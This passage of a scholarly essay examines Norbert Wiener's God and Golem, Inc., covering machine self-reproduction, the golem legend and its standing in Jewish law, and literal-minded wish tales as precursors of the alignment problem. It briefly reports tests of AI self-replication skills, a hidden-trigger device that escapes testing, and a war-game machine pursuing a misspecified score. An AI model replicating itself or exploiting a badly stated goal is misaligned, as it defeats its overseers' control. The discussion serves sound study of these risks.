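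The mathematics had uses apart from reproduction. Bose's Massachusetts Institute of Technology report *A Theory of Nonlinear Systems* (1956) had already described Wiener's theory and developed it further. Lee and Schetzen later turned it into a practical procedure for measuring unknown systems, according to *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input* (2026). The standard version of the procedure depends on bell-curve noise. If the noise in the worked example were skewed to one side, so that u³ averaged ½ instead of 0, the second coefficient would come out as 4 instead of 3. Engineers can avoid this by matching the white boxes to the actual noise. *Exact Computation of Non-Gaussian Mismatch Penalties in Wiener-Hermite Cross-Correlation Identification* (2026) deals with the error that results if they don't.

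Wiener exaggerates when he says that his white boxes can approximate any machine. Liu's reconstruction assumes that the machine has a limited memory and responds smoothly to its input. A switch that stays on for ever after one loud pulse fails the first condition.

Rare behaviour is a more serious difficulty. Wiener argues that anyone who knows how a device responds to noise knows how it responds to everything, because the noise will eventually imitate every signal. But this may take a long time. A device might act as an ordinary amplifier until it receives one particular series of forty high and low pulses. If the noise supplied a thousand random pulses a second, that series would turn up roughly once in 35 years. An engineer who copied the device after an hour's test would have a good amplifier but would not know that the original could do anything else.

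### The objection from biology

Philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that his comparison of self-copying machines with life was superficial. They said that the fine chemical structure of a machine's iron and brass has nothing to do with its function, whereas living matter is alive down to its molecules. They added that biologists already understood how living matter multiplies. The two strands of a DNA molecule separate, and each serves as a template for a new matching strand.

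Wiener grants that machines and living things reproduce differently in detail, but he replies that newer solid-state devices also depend on their fine structure, and that living things are probably not alive below the level of the molecule. He thought Gabor's method of copying machines, which was less rigid than his own, was closer to biology. His main argument is that in both cases something that could take many forms takes a particular one under the influence of something that already has it. The raw material in a cell could become many different molecules, and a white box could take on many different patterns of action. In *Cybernetics* he called the two processes "philosophically very similar".

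Wiener also thought the template account incomplete, since some signal had to pass between the gene and the surrounding molecules, and he suggested that radiation might carry it. This was a poor guess, as biologists explain the copying of DNA by chemical bonds and enzymes, with no such radiation. But the mistake doesn't affect his procedure, which rests on mathematics and circuits. He had never claimed that cells reproduce as his machine does, and the biochemists had shown that they don't.

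### Copying behaviour and building a machine

Taylor and Dorin (2020) make a stronger objection in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines. The behaviour that Wiener's procedure copies plays no active part in the copying. A black box would respond to noise in the same way if nobody were copying it. The noise generator, the multipliers and the averaging circuits do the copying, and the copy does not include them. The procedure also does not increase the number of machines. It starts with a black box and a bank of white boxes and ends with the same devices, two of which now behave alike.

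Wiener could reply that nothing reproduces without help. A virus, for example, depends on its host's cells. Taylor and Dorin report that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby even said that a yawn reproduces itself, given a room full of people. How much help self-reproduction allows is partly a matter of definition. But unlike a virus, which gives its host the instructions for making more viruses, Wiener's black box gives no instructions for making anything.

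John von Neumann had answered this objection before Wiener published his method. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951) describes a design he had worked out by 1948, in which a machine sits in a reservoir with large numbers of floating parts of about a dozen simple kinds. One unit, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. Another, B, copies descriptions. A control unit, C, has A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

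A, B and C together form a machine, D. Given a description of D, it builds another D and puts a copy of the description inside, so the new machine is exactly like the original, description included. If the description also had to describe itself, it would need to contain another description, which would need to contain another, without end. Von Neumann avoids this by having the description cover only D and having the machine use it twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy without interpreting it.

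Von Neumann also said that choosing the parts takes common sense, and according to Taylor and Dorin he warned that anyone who makes them too large defines the problem away. By this standard Wiener's parts are far too large, since they include a finished device that can imitate almost any other. Wiener knew the two projects were different. He credited von Neumann with showing that a machine could have enough parts and structure to reproduce itself, and said his own concern was a working procedure.

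Wiener's method had the advantage that engineers could make or buy its components, while von Neumann's design stayed on paper for decades. The only version von Neumann worked out in detail was a pattern of cells on a grid, and a single machine with its description needed about 200,000 cells. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, described the first implementation on a computer, with some simplifications. Von Neumann's plan left out fuel and repair, which a real machine would need. But unlike Wiener, he explained how one machine could build another.

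### Machine heredity

Wiener regards natural selection as learning by a species. It requires offspring that resemble their parents, differences that they can pass on, and some effect of those differences on survival. He argues that his copying machine allows for the first two. Because the averages and settings are never perfect, each copy differs slightly from its original. A white box can itself be copied, so the next generation inherits these differences and adds some of its own. The first white box may look nothing like the black box, but later white boxes copied from it share its structure as well as its behaviour.

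In the worked example, if every generation copied the coefficient 3 with a fresh error of about 0.09, the typical drift would grow with the square root of the number of generations, reaching about 0.9 after a hundred. Von Neumann's machine would vary differently, because its description is made of separate parts that are either right or wrong. He expected most random changes to be lethal. But if the description also covered some extra device F, a change in the section on F would leave the machine able to reproduce, and its descendants would build the altered device.

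Wiener says much less about survival. White boxes don't compete for anything, so selection would require someone to discard poor copies, or surroundings in which some kinds left more copies than others. Nils Barricelli had already created such surroundings inside a computer. Taylor and Dorin describe how, at Princeton in 1953, he filled a row of memory cells with numbers that copied themselves into other cells. In later experiments, when groups of numbers competed for the same cell, a simple game decided which got it. In several runs in 1960, more of the groups came to play with some skill. Barricelli had written the rules, but he had not designed the groups that played or the parasite that evolved in at least one run and kept its host from improving further.

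Wiener draws no conclusion about responsibility from machine heredity, but his account suggests a question he does not ask. If a machine's distant descendant does harm because of changes that nobody designed, is the maker of the first machine responsible?

A maker's responsibility for a machine that copies itself is partly the same as for a learning machine. If the copying is imperfect, the maker can know that later generations will differ without knowing how. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed artificial "plants" that would reproduce on seashores and perhaps later in deserts. He advised against letting them evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". Moore, a contemporary of Wiener, thus treated variation as something to decide at the start. A maker who decided to allow it could hardly claim to be surprised when later generations turned out differently.

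But other people may share the blame. In Wiener's procedure, someone has to supply and connect a new white box for each generation, and that person could test the last copy before making another. Von Neumann's machine needs no help once it is released among the parts it builds from, so more of the responsibility would fall on whoever released it.

### Where machine reproduction stands

No machine yet builds complete copies of itself from simple parts in the way von Neumann imagined. Copying software is easy by comparison, since any computer can duplicate a file. For an AI model, the harder part is finding somewhere to run the copy and keeping it running without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for the component skills this would require. Its paper *RepliBench* (2025) reported that the models tested succeeded at many of the components but did not yet pose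 a credible threat of replicating themselves. Those results are more than a year old and are weak evidence of what newer models can do. They also show what models can do in a test, not what they tend to do unasked.

AI systems also help to build their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Claude in its own research and programming. Because the developers want each new model to be better than the last, this work differs from copying and is closer to von Neumann's suggestion that machines above a certain level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves. As long as people at the company supervise the work and decide what to release, they are the makers of each new model and not just of its distant ancestor.

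## The golem legend and the comparison with divine creation

The golem is in the title of Wiener's book, but he mentions it only twice in the text. He meant the golem of Prague, a servant that a famous rabbi supposedly made out of clay. That story was added late to a much older body of legend, and the older versions fit his comparison differently.

### From the Talmud to Prague

The word "golem" occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means the speaker's unformed body. The oldest Jewish story of an artificial man is in the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of law and legend completed around the sixth century, but it does not contain the word, as Rubin (2013) points out in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*. Sefaria's online selection of texts, *The Golem*, includes a translation. The sage Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, but that sins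 separate people from God. He makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that the man is the work of the sages and tells him to return to his dust. In the next lines, two other rabbis study the *Sefer Yetzirah*, or "Book of Creation", every Sabbath eve and obtain a calf, which they eat.

The man Rava creates harms nobody in this story, and Zeira, not Rava, examines and destroys him.

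Later readers treated the *Sefer Yetzirah* as a guide to creating living beings. Schäfer's *Golem Variations* describes it as a handbook containing God's blueprint for the world, made up of the numbers from one to ten and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's encyclopedia entry, Judah ben Barzillai recorded legends in the early twelfth century about sages who gained the power to create living beings by studying the book. In these legends, the sages were supposed to use this power only for contemplation, and they forgot everything they had learned when they wanted to eat the calf they had created.

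German Jewish mystics of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries turned the legend into a ritual. An essay in the journal *Sapir* (2023) quotes a thirteenth-century commentary, ascribed to the much earlier scholar Saadia Gaon, in which participants walk in a circle around the figure and recite 221 "alphabets". This is close to 231, the number of pairs of different letters in the 22-letter Hebrew alphabet (22 × 21 ÷ 2). The essay compares such texts to a programmer's manual, since Hebrew letters are also numbers and the result depends on entering them correctly.

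The likeness holds for the procedure but not for the purpose. People write programs to use them, but these mystics, in the view of Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, were not trying to make a servant. According to *Brave New Golems* in the Jewish Review of Books, Scholem thought that forming the figure let the mystic contemplate God's creative power in ecstasy, and that the mystic dissolved it as soon as he had made it.

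The dangerous golem appeared later, in a tale the Christian writer Christoph Arnold published in 1674. In it, Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, in Poland, has a clay servant that grows bigger every day. To stop it, he has to rub out a letter on its forehead, but when he does, the clay collapses and crushes him. In the usual explanation, repeated in Jewish Ideas Daily's *The Golem*, removing the first letter of *emet*, "truth", leaves *met*, "dead". Cathy Gelbin, a historian of the legend, calls Arnold's tale the template for the best-known later versions. The eighteenth-century rabbi Jacob Emden told a milder version, in which the golem slaps its maker but doesn't kill him.

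Judah Loew, the rabbi of the Prague story, was a philosopher and scholar who died in 1609. Lüdicke, in *Legendary Prague*, writes that Loew probably never made a golem and that storytellers did not connect him with one until two hundred years after his death. In a common version, Loew puts a paper with God's name in the golem's mouth and takes it out before each Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, the golem goes on a rampage, and Loew has to tear the name out in the street.

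Much of the modern story comes from a book that the Polish rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909. He claimed it came from a three-century-old manuscript. Rubin calls the book a forgery and says a later book on the Prague golem, by Chayim Bloch, is a plagiarized reworking of it. Rosenberg's Loew makes the golem to protect the Jews of Prague from persecution. The *Jewish Ideas Daily* article treats this defender as a sixteenth-century figure. A reader corrected it in the comments by summarizing a 1997 article by the historian Hillel Kieval, who argued that the link with antisemitism was recent and that earlier golem stories were about the dangers of presumption within a Jewish community.

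### What Wiener took from the legend

Wiener first mentions the golem at the start of his fifth chapter, on sorcery. He says that two hundred years earlier the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who claimed to make machines that learned games or reproduced. The scholar could have saved himself only by convincing some great patron that he could make gold, as Loew had persuaded the Emperor Rudolf II that his incantations brought clay to life. Wiener adds that an inventor who proved useful to a computer company could still cast black spells in perfect safety.

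Wiener uses the golem as an example of patronage. He doesn't ask what it did or whether Loew could control it. If Lüdicke is right, his history is also wrong, because Loew would have had no golem to boast about, although Rudolf did take an interest in Jewish mysticism. But the joke about the computer company helps to explain the "Inc." in the title, because Wiener thought powerful people forgave magic when they could profit from it.

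The second mention comes on the last page, where Wiener calls the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem" of Prague. He claims to have said so already, but the remark does not appear earlier in the book. He had made a similar remark in *Cybernetics* (1948), which lists the golem among the artificial beings that people have imagined or built with the techniques of their age. The age of magic had the golem, which Wiener called bizarre and sinister. Newton's age had clockwork figures, the nineteenth century had the heat engine, and Wiener's time had devices that opened doors or aimed guns automatically.

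The passage in *Cybernetics* makes a modest point about technology, and the legend supports it well enough. The comparison has to support more in the later book, where Wiener is concerned with what makers do wrong. He could have used two versions of the legend in which the maker is at fault. In the Sabbath story, Loew once forgets a precaution that he knows he must take and has taken every week. In Arnold's version, the rabbi lets his servant grow until stopping it kills him. Wiener instead took his warnings from other tales, mostly about wishes and spells.

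### God, man and machine

The title suggests a proportion, which Wiener never writes out:

God : man = man : machine.

The proportion 8 : 4 = 4 : 2 is true because the same relation, "twice as large as", holds on both sides. Wiener's proportion likewise needs a relation that holds both between God and man and between man and machine. His text contains two such relations. The first is making a creature that can then oppose its maker, as in the game between God and the Devil, and the second is making something in one's own image.

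Throughout his chapters on reproduction, Wiener compares three ways of making something in one's own image. God is supposed to have made man in his image, parents have children in theirs, and a machine can cause another machine to behave as it does. Wiener regards the three as belonging to the same order of phenomena, and he expects the idea to upset people, as Darwin's account of human descent did. He adds that being compared to a machine offends human pride even more than being compared to an ape. But he warns readers not to take his self-copying machine as a complete model of divine creation.

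The comparison does support Wiener's use of one set of concepts for every kind of making. We can ask how much any maker specified, how much he foresaw, what his creation can do without him, and whether he can still correct it. These questions apply to a child, a checkers program or a golem, though the answers can differ.

The proportion is much weaker as a statement of likeness. A checkers program is an operative image of a checkers player because it does what the player does, but it reproduces only that small part of a person. Nobody believes that human beings are images of God in the sense of doing what God does, so "image" means something different on each side of the proportion.

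The legend doesn't fit the proportion either. In the *Sefer Yetzirah*, God forms every soul by combining the twenty-two letters, and the golem-maker uses the same letters. In Lilla's retelling of the Prague story in *Ignorance and Bliss*, Loew gives the clay the power of his own mind, but that power ultimately comes from God. The rabbi does not stand to the golem as God stands to the rabbi, because God's power is at work in both cases and the rabbi only borrows it. So a believer can accept everything in the legend and still reject the proportion.

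The golem is also a poor model of a learning machine. In the stories it obeys, grows or rages, but it does not change how it acts in response to the results. In many of the older texts it also cannot speak. A prayer-book commentary of 1560, in another selection on Sefaria, says that a person can make a new creature with the *Sefer Yetzirah* but that only God can give it speech. In Wiener's terms, the golem is closest to a checkers player with fixed weights. It may do great damage, but it won't surprise its maker by learning to act differently.

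A further difference is that the golem's maker can undo it. Jewish Ideas Daily's *The Postmodern Golem*, an essay about armed drones, claims that people today, unlike Loew, have no letter to erase. This exaggerates the problem for a single machine, which somebody can usually switch off. The claim is closer to the truth for a design, because destroying one example achieves little once many people have the program or know how to build the device. Wiener thought that the knowledge behind automation was irreversible. Erasing the letter is also not always as easy as the essay implies, since it killed the rabbi in Arnold's tale.

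Comparing makers to God does not show that they are responsible for their machines. Believers do not ordinarily blame God for what human beings do, so a manufacturer might use the comparison to excuse himself. His responsibility has to come from the fact that, unlike God, he works among other people, who bear the risks of what he makes and can demand an explanation.

### The golem of Rehovot

Scholem soon compared the golem and the computer publicly, in a speech at the dedication of a new Israeli machine. In 1963 engineers at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, finished a successor to WEIZAC, the country's first computer. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* recounts that Scholem suggested naming the new computer Golem Aleph, or "Golem number one". Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name, which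 he did on 17 June 1965. *Commentary* magazine printed the speech the following year.

Scholem compared Loew's golem of Prague with the computer, the new golem, point by point and not entirely seriously. Loew's golem depended on the twenty-two letters of the alphabet, while the computer used only two symbols, zero and one, a simplification Scholem thought the Kabbalists, the Jewish mystics, would have welcomed. The old golem was powered by the name of God and had the shape of a man, whereas the computer ran on electricity and lacked outward beauty. The old golem also grew, while engineers expected computers to shrink.

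Scholem also doubted that the golem of Prague could correct his mistakes, whereas the new one seemed able "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself". This difference matters most for Wiener's argument. Scholem congratulated the new golem's makers on outdoing the ancient ones. By Wiener's definition, though, a computer learns only when it runs a program like Samuel's, and the machine at Rehovot was used for more routine work. JTA's *Weizmann Institute Constructs Electronic Computer of Great Speed*, a news agency report from its inauguration, mentions that it could plot ocean tides and currents. Pekeris was already talking of a "Super Golem" to forecast the next day's weather.

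According to Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth*, Scholem named John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener as the two men who "contributed more than anyone else to the magic that has produced the modern Golem". Von Neumann had a direct connection with the institute, since Pekeris had worked with him at Princeton, as Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology* records. Wiener's part in the naming is less clear. His book had come out the year before the speech, but the golem was an obvious comparison for a historian of Jewish mysticism, who had no need of an American mathematician to suggest it. The tribute shows that Scholem knew of Wiener's work on machines, and leaves open whether he had read *God and Golem, Inc.*

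Scholem ended his speech by asking the golem and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world. Some religious readers found a firmer message in the speech than he had intended. Klein, reviewing *The Messianic Idea in Judaism and Other Essays on Jewish Spirituality*, the collection in which Scholem reprinted the speech, wrote that computers can only carry out the will of their scientific masters and lack the divine spark that enables people to think independently and to love. Klein's first claim is close to what Samuel told Wiener. But Scholem had praised the machine for learning from its mistakes, and that capacity makes it hard to say that a computer only carries out its masters' will.

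### The golem's standing in Jewish law

Azriel Rosenfeld's *Religion and the Robot* (1966) asks whether Jewish law could count a robot as a person, and treats the golem as a legal precedent. Rosenfeld was an ordained rabbi and a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, and he wrote for *Tradition*, an Orthodox Jewish journal. He defines a robot as a computer that can pass Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator converses with it by teletype and cannot tell it from a human being, however long and cleverly he tries.

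Rosenfeld considers whether human form, intelligence or human parentage makes someone legally human. An early rabbinic ruling that a newborn lacking human form "is not a child" seems to make form essential. But around 1800 Rabbi Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague, in the case of a severely deformed baby, ruled that the old text concerned only the mother's ritual purity and that killing the baby would be murder. Intelligence is not essential either. A seventeenth-century rabbi doubted whether the law fully protected people without understanding, but later authorities rejected his doubt. Rosenfeld concludes that anyone with human parents is legally human, whatever their form or intelligence. He then asks whether something without human parents could be human too.

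Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi (1658–1718), known as the Chakham Tzevi, asked whether a golem, like the man Rava had created, could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten for public prayer. He supposed that it might be Jewish, because a sage's creation is like his child. He decided that it could not be counted, because Rabbi Zeira had destroyed Rava's creation, which a righteous person would not have done to a human being. Ashkenazi also suggested that killing a golem might not carry the death penalty, since the biblical verse on murder can be read as applying only to a man who grew inside another human being.

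His son Jacob Emden, who told the story of the slap, agreed that a golem could not join a minyan, but for a different reason. Emden said that Rava's man had no intelligence, ran errands like a trained dog, and was an animal in human shape. Rosenfeld noticed that nearly all the later authorities gave this sort of reason, and that none of them settled the matter by saying that a golem has no parents. He inferred that they might well have accepted an intelligent golem as human, and a robot that could have conversed with Rabbi Zeira would qualify.

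This argument is ingenious but not very secure. The rabbis were discussing a creature that couldn't speak, and they may have mentioned its lack of intelligence only because that was its most obvious feature. Rosenfeld cautions against arguing from the Talmud's silence when he discusses whether dolphins could be human. He also reports an objection from within the tradition, that no human can create intelligence because it belongs to the soul. Another commentator wrote only that Rava had not received help from above to give his man speech. Rosenfeld takes this as leaving the possibility open, and advises waiting to see what research on artificial intelligence achieves.

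Sixty years later, language models answer when people speak to them, so Zeira's test in its simplest form would no longer identify an artificial man. That doesn't settle Rosenfeld's question, because he quotes the medieval commentator Rashi, who understood the human power of speech as intelligence together with speaking, and adds that a parrot has no soul. A rabbi today would have to decide whether a fluent answer is enough evidence of understanding.

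The authorities Rosenfeld quotes discuss what a golem is, but not who must pay for damage it causes. Other parts of Jewish law suggest how the two questions might be connected. In Exodus, the owner of an ox that gores is liable, and much more so if people had warned him. The Mishnah, the early rabbinic code, records a dispute about why an owner pays for damage done by his ox but not by his slave. The Pharisees answer that a slave has understanding and could burn a neighbour's crop just to make his master pay.

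If Emden was right that a golem is an animal in human shape, its owner would presumably pay for harm it causes as he would for harm caused by his ox. The same reasoning might release the owner if Rosenfeld's intelligent golem is more like a person, and the injured neighbour would then have to seek payment from a creature that owns nothing. This is an extrapolation, not a ruling, but it shows how treating a machine as more of a person could reduce its maker's or owner's responsibility.

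### Religious replies to the comparison

Wiener expected religious readers to take offence, and Rosenfeld reports that some people did consider building intelligent machines a serious transgression, an attempt to rival God like the Tower of Babel. Rosenfeld disagreed. One commentary called Rava's act improper, but only because Rava appealed directly to God for help, and another began by calling it entirely permissible. Rosenfeld thought the motive mattered more than the project, and he ended with the verse from Psalm 139, urging his readers to build their golems in the sight of God. He doesn't mention Wiener, but the two men agree that curiosity about such machines is legitimate and that the purpose behind them can be sinful.

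A later Christian essay, *Theology of Robots*, suggests three possible reasons for the unease. People may fear losing their place at the summit of creation, they may feel something like sibling rivalry towards a younger brother who could supplant them in God's love, and they may think it immoral to build a likeness of man, and hence of God. The first two reasons concern wounded pride, which was also Wiener's diagnosis. The third is a moral objection, which Wiener's remarks about pride do not answer. To answer it, he would have to show that a machine that copies some human abilities is not an image in the sense the objector cares about. His distinction between looking like something and doing what it does could help, but he never applies it to the religious objection.

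In January 2025, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that addresses the question of responsibility. *Antiqua et nova* says that only persons can be moral agents in the full sense. It also says that systems which learn make it harder to trace how a result came about, and therefore harder to determine who is responsible for a bad one. It concludes that human decision-makers must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that there must be accountability at each stage.

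Wiener would have agreed with that rule, but the Vatican argues for it in nearly the opposite way. He puts God, man and machine under one set of concepts and then warns people against giving up their part. The Vatican starts by separating human beings from machines, because it believes that God made people in his image and that machines are only human products. Someone who rejects the theology can still accept the rule, which requires only that present machines cannot answer for what they do. The rule is harder to apply when a hospital buys a diagnostic system from one company, which built it on another company's model, and a doctor follows its advice. All of them have made decisions, and the rule does not specify how much blame each deserves.

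## Magic that grants exactly what was asked

Wiener objects to sorcery on two grounds and applies both to automatic machines. The first is moral. He calls turning automation to private profit or nuclear war simony, or sorcery, after Simon Magus, who tries to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter in the New Testament. The second is that magic endangers the person who uses it, whatever their motives. Wiener supports this with three stories, which he had already told in 1960 and 1961.

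### The jinni, the broom and the paw

In a tale from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman nets a jar closed with the seal of Solomon and lets out a jinni. The jinni had once meant to reward whoever freed him, but after ages in the jar he has decided to kill the man instead. The fisherman plays on the jinni's vanity, gets him to show how someone so large could fit in the small jar, and closes the lid on him.

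In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy has to fill a water butt while his master is away. He remembers enough of a spell to make a broom fetch the water for him. The broom works promptly, but when the butt overflows, the boy finds he doesn't know the words to stop the broom. In the version Wiener tells in *Cybernetics*, the boy breaks the broom in two, both halves go on fetching water, and the sorcerer comes home just in time.

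"The Monkey's Paw", by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, has no such rescue. A sergeant-major back from India shows an elderly couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The husband wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that the machinery has killed him. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish for their son to come back, hear a knock at the door, and use the last wish to send away whatever is outside.

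Wiener thought that all three stories had the same point. He wrote that magic is literal-minded and gives you what you ask for, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend". This is true of the monkey's paw but not of the jinni, since the fisherman never asks for anything and is in danger because the servant he has freed is hostile. The apprentice's case is in between. His order did leave out when to stop, but he would be safe if he could halt the broom, because he soon sees what is wrong, while the couple with the paw see nothing wrong until their son is dead.

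The stories show three different dangers: a hostile servant, a process that nobody can stop, and a wish met to the letter. Wiener saw the last two in machines, but he did not think machines had any ill will. He came closest to the hostile servant, the jinni, in his 1960 *Science* article, which compared machines to slaves. He argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible, and that many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their Roman owners. The argument from literal-mindedness is instead about machines that obey too well, and it holds even if they never become clever enough to get their own way.

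The two dangers that the machines do share make each other worse. A badly worded order does little harm if the person who gave it sees the results early and can withdraw it. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The order was foolish from the start, but it became ruinous only because of the delay. If the factory makes a million bottles a month, he has six million that he cannot sell.

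Jacobs's story is a weaker model for a machine than Wiener supposed. If the talisman had granted the wish without regard to the son's life, he would probably have survived, because most ways of getting £200 don't involve a death. But a holy man had made the paw to show the folly of defying fate, so the harm was part of its design. People who build machines usually want to benefit from them, so Wiener needs some other reason to expect that the machines will harm whatever their builders forget to mention.

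### The war machine

In Wiener's account, learning requires a clear test of performance. He contrasts such a test with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hedgehogs serving as balls unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody could learn to win that game, because winning has no fixed meaning in it. Whoever writes a test for a war or a factory will include some things and leave others out.

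Anything left out by the person who sets the machine's goal has no weight in its score. The machine will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in score, even though destroying it is not the goal. This does no harm while the omitted thing and the score are independent, as the son's life and the £200 in "The Monkey's Paw" ordinarily would be. But if sacrificing the omitted thing raises the score, a machine that searches widely will tend to find that option, which makes it more dangerous than a poorer machine that might miss it.

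Wiener wrote that a machine set to win a war game, under a conventional definition of victory, would pursue victory even if it meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition explicitly included survival. The machine's test of success was also likely to be bad, because nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The machine could learn only from war games, which had always lagged behind real war. Wiener repeated the saying that good generals fight the last war and bad ones the war before that.

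The Estonian academician Gustav Naan turned the argument into a joke in his introductory essay for the 1969 Estonian translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Kull reprints the passage in the history column *Aivar Kulli ajalootund. Tehisaru vanaisa Norbert Wiener*. A "machine worshiper" in country X asks a very clever computer for the best strategy for a nuclear war against country Y. He defines victory as enemy losses considerably greater than his own. The computer finds a strategy that will make the enemy's losses twice as large. When someone later asks for the figures, they turn out to be 210 per cent of the enemy's population and 105 per cent of country X's.

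A side cannot lose more than all its people, so a machine could reach such figures only by counting people whom its earlier strikes had already killed. If it counted each person once, both sides would lose 100 per cent, and the strategy would not be a victory even by the machine worshiper's definition. Naan's main point still holds. He wrote that the computer's answers always have the form "if this, then that", and that people have to supply the "if".

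Suppose the machine compares Naan's strategy with a limited attack and with no war, and scores each option as the enemy's losses minus its own side's.

| Strategy | Enemy's losses (% of population) | Own losses (% of population) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out attack | 210 | 105 | 105 |
| Limited attack | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No war | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine chooses the all-out attack. Scoring by the ratio of losses, as in the joke, gives the same choice, because the all-out attack scores 2 and the limited one scores 1.5. Peace gets no score, because zero divided by zero is undefined.

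Counting the country's own dead more heavily, an obvious repair, puts peace first only if each counts more than twice as much as an enemy's. At a weight of 1.6, the all-out attack still scores 210 − 168 = 42, compared with −0.2 for the limited attack and 0 for peace. The weight would need to be higher still if the machine found a strategy that killed more of the enemy for each of the country's own dead.

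Wiener suggested writing survival into the definition. Suppose the planners go back to the original score and forbid any strategy that would kill more than 10 per cent of their own population. This rules out the all-out attack, but the machine would then choose the limited attack, which scores 1 point, over peace, which scores 0. In a country of 50 million people, it would start a war that killed a million of them while still meeting the survival condition.

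Such a condition also depends on somebody's forecast. If the planners enter losses of 5 per cent for an attack that would cause 60, the limit will not rule it out. Wiener thought errors of this kind likely. He wrote that those who guessed at the least damage could pass as patriots, and that without a winnable war the armed services would lose much of their purpose and the missile companies their ideal market. This answers the objection that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out national survival. Planners might include it and still get it wrong, because they had reasons to believe a low estimate.

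Wiener had little evidence that anyone was planning such machines. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea. His argument doesn't depend on such plans, though, because it applies to any task whose test for success leaves out something that matters.

### From 1950 to 1964

Wiener had been using stories of magic for more than a decade before *God and Golem, Inc.* According to the extracts in Kull, *The Human Use of Human Beings* compares some of the men directing science to sorcerer's apprentices, who call up spirits they cannot control. The apprentices' fault is recklessness, not the wording of their order. The book also warns people not to let a machine decide their problems until they have examined its operating principles and are sure they can accept them.

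Wiener's *Science* article of May 1960 treated literal-mindedness as a problem of communication. He expected trouble wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose and one has an incomplete message about that purpose. A war machine with the wrong rules might win "a nominal victory on points" even if the nation did not survive. In the sentence that later writers quote most, he concluded that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to intervene effectively, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Otherwise they may have given it only "a colorful imitation of it".

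In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener says that people must ask for what they really want and not for what they think they want. A machine lacks the "prejudices and emotional compromises" that allow people to call destruction victory. Better communication can't solve this problem, because a machine that carried out a general's orders exactly as he meant them would still lead him to disaster if he was deceiving himself about what winning meant.

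*God and Golem, Inc.* covers both faults, since it distinguishes what people ask for from what they intend and from what they should have asked for. It adds an account of who gains from a bad definition of victory and explains why the problem had not been more serious before. Wiener thought people had always had a partial and inadequate view of their own purposes, but their tools had been too weak for this to do much harm. As the tools improved, engineers would have to get better at stating what the tools were for.

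According to Wiener, people normally look a little way ahead, act, and look again, so the feedback passes through a person. Someone who designs a machine to pursue a goal by itself has to foresee every step. Wiener concluded that automation would demand more thought from people, and he mocked the hope of lying in a hammock while robot slaves did the work.

In all three of Wiener's tellings of "The Monkey's Paw", the company pays the parents £200 without accepting any responsibility for their son's death, and he never comments on this. He uses the story to warn the person who makes the wish, but the factory that owned the machinery faces no consequence beyond the payment.

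### Russell and the alignment problem

Researchers now call the problem of giving AI systems the purposes people really have the alignment problem, or value alignment. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, write that Wiener had already described it in 1960, and they quote his passage about the purpose put into the machine. They use it to support their proposal that machines learn good conduct from moral examples, because human values are too complex to write down. Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes (2022), in *Toward Ethical AIED*, a chapter on AI in education, quote the same sentence and say that its caution has been largely disregarded. Their version leaves out the word "efficiently", so Wiener seems to mean only machines that nobody can interfere with at all. His actual condition also covers cases where an operator has a working switch but doesn't know in time that he should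 use it.

Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes also report that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, returned to Wiener's observations to question the assumptions of the whole field. Russell questions what he calls the standard model, which he describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In this model, people define the objectives and the machine does the rest. The more likely a machine is to achieve its objectives, the more intelligent it is considered to be. Samuel's checkers program and the war machine both fit this description.

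Russell argues that the standard model will become untenable in practice because people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly. His usual example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, he says the risk comes from the unpredictable and possibly irreversible effects of a process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Wiener's argument in his 1960 sentence has the same structure but depends on speed. He thought a machine could act too fast for people to correct it, even if it was not more intelligent than anyone.

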